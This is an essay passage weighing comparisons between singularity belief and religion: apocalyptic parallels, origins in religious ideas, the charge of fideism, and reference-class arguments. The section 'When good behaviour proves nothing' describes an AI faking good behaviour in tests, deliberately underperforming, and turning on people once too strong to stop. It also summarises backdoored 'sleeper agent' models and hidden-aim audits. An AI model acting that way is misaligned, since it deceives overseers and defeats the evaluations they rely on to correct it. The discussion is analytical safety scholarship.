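Kelly's objection does make some dangers less likely. An AI that wanted to build a new virus or an army of robots would need laboratories or factories, and its first attempts would probably fail, as nine out of ten of the protein designs did. The plan that starts with emailed orders and ends two days later with self-assembling machines is no more plausible when the AI means harm. Such delays and failures would give people some chance to notice what the AI was doing and stop it, unless it could get the work done in ordinary laboratories that did not know what they were making.

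By 2017 Kelly had stopped telling people to relax. He still considered superhuman AI a remote threat, and thought it should govern policy no more than the chance of an asteroid strike. But he called the threat worth considering, and agreed with those who wanted to give AI values that match people's.

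## The comparison with religious belief

Kelly also wrote in his 2017 essay that expecting a takeover by superhuman AI was closer to a religious belief than to a scientific one. His title, *The AI Cargo Cult*, refers to Pacific islanders who built imitation airstrips after the Second World War in the hope that planes full of supplies would come back. Kelly meant that believers in superintelligence have no evidence for their assumptions. Other critics who make the comparison mean that the singularity story is the same kind of story as religious ones, that the idea descends from religious ideas, that its believers treat nothing as evidence against it, or that people who promise a new world have always been wrong. Only some of these five accusations, if true, would be reasons to doubt that superintelligence is coming.

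### The same story

The best-known comparison is a joking name for the singularity, the "Rapture of the Nerds". Many evangelical Christians believe in the Rapture, when God will lift the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Science fiction writers have long used the phrase, and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross made it the title of a 2012 novel.

*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) lists four features that Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, finds both in Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing and in the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil and Moravec divide the world in two, with mind, software and machines on one side and body, hardware and biology on the other. They feel alienated from the world as it is, because brains learn slowly and bodies die. They expect a glorious new world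 of computation. They expect people to enter it by leaving their mortal bodies behind and copying their minds into machines.

Even the order of events is similar. In the Book of Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces it with a New Jerusalem. In the technological version, machines create a paradise on Earth and then replace biological life, and intelligence spreads across the universe in what Moravec calls a "Mind Fire".

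Jaron Lanier, whose criticisms Kurzweil answered in *One Half an Argument*, wrote in a 2010 newspaper article that engineers were creating a new religion. The anthropologist Beth Singler sees a tension in the communities she studies, which are openly atheist and regard religion as the opposite of rational thought but still return to religious stories.

Kurzweil's school resembles religion much more closely than Good's does. Good's argument is about a machine that designs better machines, and it doesn't require uploading, contempt for the body or a paradise. Predictions of AI catastrophe also differ from religious ones. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan points out that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas human extinction would end it. Religion News Service notes that prophets of destruction tell people to repent,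 while people who speculate about an AI apocalypse tell developers to work on alignment.

But even a perfect likeness would not show that the story is false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist who was also a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom". Some scientists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like the creation story in Genesis. In 1965 radio astronomers reported a faint glow left over from the hot early universe, and most of the doubters accepted the theory, even though it still resembled Genesis.

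The likeness can help to explain why people find an idea attractive. *Future of AI 5* (2016) compares belief in the singularity with the hope of eternal life in paradise, which people without religion have to give up. Someone who badly wants to live for ever may accept poor evidence that it is possible. Money and power can have the same effect. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker argues that such visions of the future offer technology billionaires a kind of salvation, and an excuse for gathering more money and power. Motives like these are a good reason to give less weight to a believer's confidence and to check the argument more carefully. They can't replace that check, because the things people want sometimes do happen.

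### Where the idea came from

In a 2011 blog post, *Federov's Rapture*, Stross also traced one root of singularity thinking to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian who wanted humanity to use science to raise the dead. The LessWrong user jfm (2011), who linked to the post, was not sure it was more than guilt by association.

Other readers there were sure that the ancestry didn't matter. One asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was. The same reader observed that the Enlightenment owes a good deal to the Protestant Reformation, which began with Martin Luther, a vicious antisemite, so by Stross's method anyone who claims the Enlightenment's heritage is antisemitic. Another reader pointed out that the ancestry would matter only if believers today still share some of Fyodorov's mistakes.

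Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a more serious charge of this kind in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They trace the pursuit of AGI to a family of movements that includes transhumanism, which aims to overcome human limits with technology, and they trace those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. If they are right, people should look hard for eugenic assumptions in what AI companies are trying to build, and for whom. But the origin of a company's aims is not evidence of whether its engineers will achieve them.

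Moynihan goes much further back, to late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham, who emphasised God's power so strongly that they imagined an agent whom no human standard of goodness could bind. They distinguished what such a God could do from the narrower range of things God actually does. Moynihan compares this with the modern distinction between what a superintelligence could do and what an aligned one would do. A closer ancestor is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a twentieth-century Jesuit priest. He believed that technology was joining humanity into a kind of planetary brain, and that intelligence would eventually leave the human body behind.

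Philosophers have argued for decades about what a belief's religious origins prove. In 1949 Karl Löwith claimed that the modern idea of progress was only a secular form of the Christian hope for the end of history, and was therefore illegitimate. Moynihan calls this method "genealogical undermining", because it attacks a belief by showing that its origins had little to do with reason.

Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that people had not taken the idea of progress from religion. They came to see history as their own work because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. But Christianity had taught them to ask where all of history was heading, and when its answer failed, they tried to answer the question with the idea of progress, which was sound but too modest for that.

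Blumenberg's account is more useful for thinking about the singularity because it suggests that an old habit of hoping for a final answer may lead people to expect more than their evidence supports. A researcher with good evidence that AI will speed up drug design, for example, may slip into expecting it to abolish death and settle every human disagreement. Moynihan, a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, accepts that religious habits can distort how people think about the danger from AI, but denies that this makes the danger any less real.

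### Belief without grounds

The claim that believers lack evidence is more relevant to whether anyone should agree with them. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello make this claim in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. Fideism means holding a belief on faith, without adequate support from reason or observation.

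They begin with a class of events that are "weighty, unseen, and temporally removed". An event is weighty if knowing about it would greatly change a rational person's beliefs and behaviour. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody can observe yet, and temporally removed if it lies beyond the recent past or the immediate future. Their main examples are Christian miracles such as the Resurrection. They also include the singularity, which they define as the arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than people.

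They allow three possible bases for believing in such an event:

- Rationalism requires a logically valid argument whose premises are all at least probable.
- Empiricism requires direct observation of the being or event, perhaps with some reasoning added.
- Fideism accepts the belief although every argument for it has at least one premise that is no more likely to be true than false.

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so a believer who does not rely on faith alone needs a good argument. Bringsjord and colleagues think the best one is Good's, in the three-step form Chalmers gave it. They agree that the argument is valid and focus on its first premise, that people will build human-level AI.

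They argued that this premise is not beyond reasonable doubt, because the human mind might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. They also argued that observation didn't support it. In 2012, they wrote, a sharp toddler could converse far better than any machine, and no machine could take the mathematical definition of a function and write a program to compute it, even when the function was simple enough for an introductory programming class. They thought the premise was not even probable, since people had worked on the mechanics of reasoning since Aristotle and still had no machine that could program as well as a mediocre beginner. They admitted that this wasn't much of an argument.

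They also complained that no believer had explained what superhuman intelligence would consist of, and they did not think speed alone was enough. Programmers already know a method for playing perfect chess, but it is far too slow to use. If aliens arrived with computers fast enough to run it, nobody should be very impressed.

They concluded that believers in the singularity are fideists, though their belief might still be true. In a harsher abstract from 2011, Bringsjord and Bringsjord had concluded that nobody should take the belief seriously unless people were willing to welcome it as "a religious view of the lowest order".

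The volume prints two replies. Vinge wrote that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for new technology have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He didn't mind if some of them had a little faith, because without it entrepreneurs would fail less often but also produce fewer wonderful inventions. He suggested filling in the missing definition by imagining a machine that could pass a demanding Turing test, and then imagining it running much faster. He was delighted by the challenge about writing programs ("Tell me more!") and thought computers of the day could probably meet it.

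In the other reply, Michael Anissimov, a writer on the singularity, asked what reason there was to think that the mind does anything an ordinary computer can't. He argued that most cognitive scientists regard intelligence as a collection of procedures, and that a computer can carry out any procedure that someone can state exactly.

Anissimov is right that a bare possibility is not enough. Minds might be able to do things that no ordinary computer can, so the first premise isn't certain, but hardly anyone had said it was. To reasonably doubt the premise, we would need some evidence that minds really work that way.

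The demand for a definition is also unfair in the form Bringsjord and colleagues gave it. They wanted to know which functions a superintelligence could compute that people could not. A patient clerk with enough time and paper can compute whatever an ordinary computer can, so by this standard no ordinary computer could be more intelligent than the clerk. It is hard to see how Einstein could be more intelligent than the clerk either.

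Their evidence from observation was fair when they wrote it, but more recent evidence counts against their view. Machines now converse better than any toddler. AI models write most of the new code at Anthropic and can easily do the exercises in an introductory programming class. (Some functions that a mathematician can define have no program that computes them, so neither a machine nor a person could write one.) Most of the experts on the LEAP panel think AGI is likely before 2100. Someone who believes today that machines will match people at most intellectual work therefore has grounds for that belief and passes the test.

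The last premise has gained much less support, because the measurements from Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet enough to determine whether self-improvement would continue. The evidence still doesn't justify certainty that human-level AI will soon lead to something far beyond human understanding.

The test is also lenient in one way, because it counts a belief as rational if each premise of a valid argument is probable. If each of the three steps in Chalmers's argument has a 60% chance once the steps before it have happened, the chance of reaching superintelligence is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so someone could pass the test and still be wrong to expect superintelligence.

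The 22% figure also shows that the accusation doesn't apply to many people who worry about superintelligence. They think it might come soon but don't believe that it will, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Even among those who do believe, few are fideists in the usual sense, as one reader pointed out in reply to jfm. A fideist thinks that faith needs no evidence, but most believers in the singularity think that they need evidence and have it. They could be wrong about the evidence without being fideists.

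In her chapter of the same volume, *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot examines a narrower belief, that people will live for ever as software. She finds it in Kurzweil, Moravec and others, and it closely parallels the promise of a soul in heaven. One of her doubts is about identity. If a technician makes two copies of your mind, they can't both be you, because they are two different individuals. But if each is merely a copy, then a single copy would have been merely a copy too. Proudfoot thinks that the fear of death may help explain why people believe in software immortality, but she acknowledges that this does not refute the singularity hypothesis. The problem about copies doesn't refute it either, since a superintelligence could arrive without making anyone immortal.

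### When good behaviour proves nothing

A belief can also resemble a religious one because its defenders have an answer ready for any evidence against it. John Danaher makes this comparison in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). He has some sympathy for people who fear AI and wants to improve their arguments. He criticizes one step in Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*.

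The religious half of the comparison starts from the problem of evil. Suppose a deer burns slowly to death in a forest fire and no one ever knows about it. The suffering seems pointless, so it probably is. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering, so such a God probably does not exist. Sceptical theists accept that the suffering seems pointless but deny that anyone can conclude that it is. They say that people understand only a little of reality, and that God may have reasons beyond human understanding.

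The other half starts from an obvious suggestion for making AI safe: keep it in a closed environment, test it repeatedly, and release it only if it always behaves well. Bostrom objects that an AI with dangerous aims would also behave well, because it would know that good behavior would get it released. It might even fail some tests on purpose to seem less capable. Once it was too strong to stop, it would act on its real aims. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

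| | Sceptical theism | The treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| What people observe | Suffering that seems pointless | An AI that behaves well in every test |
| What critics conclude | A good God probably does not exist | The AI is probably safe |
| Why defenders reject this | God may have reasons that people can't understand | The AI may have plans that people can't detect |
| What the defence costs | Nobody can tell when suffering is bad overall | Nobody can tell when an AI is safe |

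Philosophers have attacked sceptical theism mainly for its implications. If you find a badly injured child tied to a tree, you should obviously help. But if terrible suffering may always serve some hidden good, then for all you know, helping will do more harm than leaving the child there.

Danaher argues that the treacherous turn may create a similar problem. If an AI can hide its abilities, a dangerous one may already exist. In 2015 he suggested, not very seriously, that Google's self-driving car might be such an AI. One could conclude that this worry is absurd, like doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow because past sunrises don't prove it will. Or one could conclude that Bostrom is right but doesn't go far enough, and that people should stop all AI research at once. Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions, but he wants the people in the debate to say how likely a scenario has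 to be before anyone should take it seriously.

Good behaviour can be weak evidence that an AI is safe without being worthless. Its strength depends on how often a dangerous AI would behave equally well. Suppose a new AI has a 10% chance of having dangerous aims, and one in five dangerous AIs could fool every test. Of 1,000 new AIs, 100 would be dangerous, and 20 of those would be undetectable. If the tests catch the other 80, an AI that passes still has about a 2% chance of being dangerous (20 out of 920). The tests cut the risk by nearly four-fifths, but repeating them would not remove the rest.

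To reduce it further, engineers need a different kind of test, one that is possible with an AI but not with God. They can run an AI a thousand times, try to make it believe that no one is watching, and partly look inside its mind. Bostrom foresaw that a clever enough AI would realise this and disguise even its thoughts. But if AI improves by degrees, AIs that lie clumsily should appear before AIs that lie perfectly, and engineers should catch some of them.

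Researchers have begun to test this by building deceptive models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behavior, so Bostrom was right that a model can behave well in training and badly later. In 2025, other researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not.

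Either experiment could have turned out differently, so the treacherous turn is open to evidence, unlike a hidden divine purpose. But neither experiment shows that anyone could catch a system cleverer than its testers, the case that worried Bostrom.

Doubt about an AI's aims need not cause paralysis either. A bank can't tell an honest clerk from a patient thief by watching them behave well for a year. It can still stay open without accusing everyone, because it requires two people to open the vault and limits what one dishonest employee can steal. Similar limits on what an AI can do would protect people whether or not it was deceiving them, as long as it couldn't get around those limits.

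### A record of failed prophecies

In 1919 Mabel Barltrop, a widow in the English town of Bedford, declared herself the daughter of God. Her followers, the Panacea Society, bought houses near what they believed was the original Garden of Eden. They campaigned for the bishops of the Church of England to open a sealed box of prophecies, but the bishops never came. According to Geraci and Robinson, the last member died in 2012, still waiting for Christ to return, and six years later scholars met on the society's lawn to discuss AI and the apocalypse.

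In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a LessWrong user called taw argued that belief in the singularity belongs to the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and that such beliefs have a success rate of 0%. A bad enough record is a reason to think that a prediction is false, unlike a resemblance to a religious story or descent from a religious idea.

The method, which psychologists call taking the outside view, has good evidence behind it in other settings. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. They finished about three days before, no earlier than people who hadn't made detailed plans. Students in Japan expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, just as they had with earlier essays. They would have predicted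 better by ignoring their plans and asking what had happened last time.

Yudkowsky replied to taw in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He accepted the results about shopping and homework, where each new case belongs to the same class as earlier ones, but argued that people can't agree which class the singularity belongs to. He called the resulting argument "reference class tennis", since each side can always respond with another class.

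Robin Hanson puts the singularity in the same class as the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each change sped up growth by a factor of about 57 to 267. Another jump of that size would shorten the doubling time to roughly three to fourteen weeks, though Hanson estimates one to two weeks. Yudkowsky preferred a class with only two members, the origin of life and the moment when human designers joined evolution as a source of new designs. He concluded from this class that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look foolish.

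Hanson answered that he had never meant to end the discussion with a single projection. He thought the real question was which general concepts people should use and how well those concepts had worked elsewhere. The two had a similar exchange in 2005 on the Extropians' mailing list, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. One participant proposed collecting every prediction of an event supposedly unlike any other and counting how many came true. The other objected that if the right reference class isn't obvious, nobody can make one up and call the result an outside view. People now use "outside view" for so many different things that *Taboo “Outside View”* recommends dropping the term.

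Yudkowsky is right that the answer depends on the choice of reference class. The figure of 0% leaves out farming and the Industrial Revolution, which did bring new worlds, though hardly anyone had predicted them. It is also a biased test of predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to count one that came true.

Still, taw's class deserves some weight, because very many people have confidently expected a new world within their lifetimes and been disappointed. It is most useful as a starting point. Suppose the record suggests a 1% chance that any such prediction is true. If someone then finds evidence that is fifty times as likely if this prediction is true as if it is false, the chance rises to about 34%. The Panacea Society had a sealed box but never found evidence that raised the chance. Forecasters of superintelligence can point to machines that have proved famous conjectures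 and now help to build their own successors. People can dispute how much more likely such evidence is if superintelligence is coming, but they have to argue about that directly, because the record of failed prophecies can't settle it.

### Whether the deniers have a faith too

Floridi (2015), in *Singularitarians, atheists, and why the problem with artificial intelligence is H.A.L*, criticises both sides, which he calls "churches". One believes in the singularity, and the other, whose members he calls "AItheists", believes that there are things computers can never do.

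Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, criticizes both sides, though not from exactly halfway between them. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* he calls true AI "utterly implausible", and compares people who fear it to someone who enters a dark room and panics about monsters instead of turning on the light. His later *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* argues that AI is still a revolution, because machines can now act successfully without being intelligent. He thinks denying this is as wrong as expecting a singularity.

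The distinction between acting well and understanding is worth making, but it is less reassuring than Floridi suggests. A program that finds and exploits a flaw in a hospital's computers puts patients at the same risk whether or not it understands anything. Likewise, if a machine without any understanding could design a better machine, Good's loop would still run.

In his reply to Bringsjord and colleagues, Anissimov suspects that many people who deny the singularity start from a feeling that humans are special and look for arguments afterwards. People once believed that an immaterial soul moved the body, and that humans were separate from the animal kingdom. Scientists gave up both ideas, and he expects the belief that only humans can be intelligent to be abandoned too.

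This has the same weaknesses as the accusations against believers. A wish to be special may explain why someone holds a view, but it doesn't refute the view. Anissimov's list of abandoned ideas is another reference class, and a critic could answer it with a list of things people wrongly expected machines to do by now.

The test for fideism works better against the deniers, because they can hardly object to the standard. The claim that no machine will ever match the human mind is weighty, and it concerns the whole of the future, which nobody has seen. Nobody has proved it, and what people have observed since 2012 mostly counts against it. Anyone who is certain of it therefore believes it on faith, by the same test that classed the singularity's believers as fideists. But few of the sceptics in this debate claim so much, and a person can say that a case is unproven without relying on faith.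 Aaronson thought that superhuman AI was possible but probably very far off, Kelly thinks that it will achieve less than people expect, and Thorstad asks for better evidence that its growth would accelerate.
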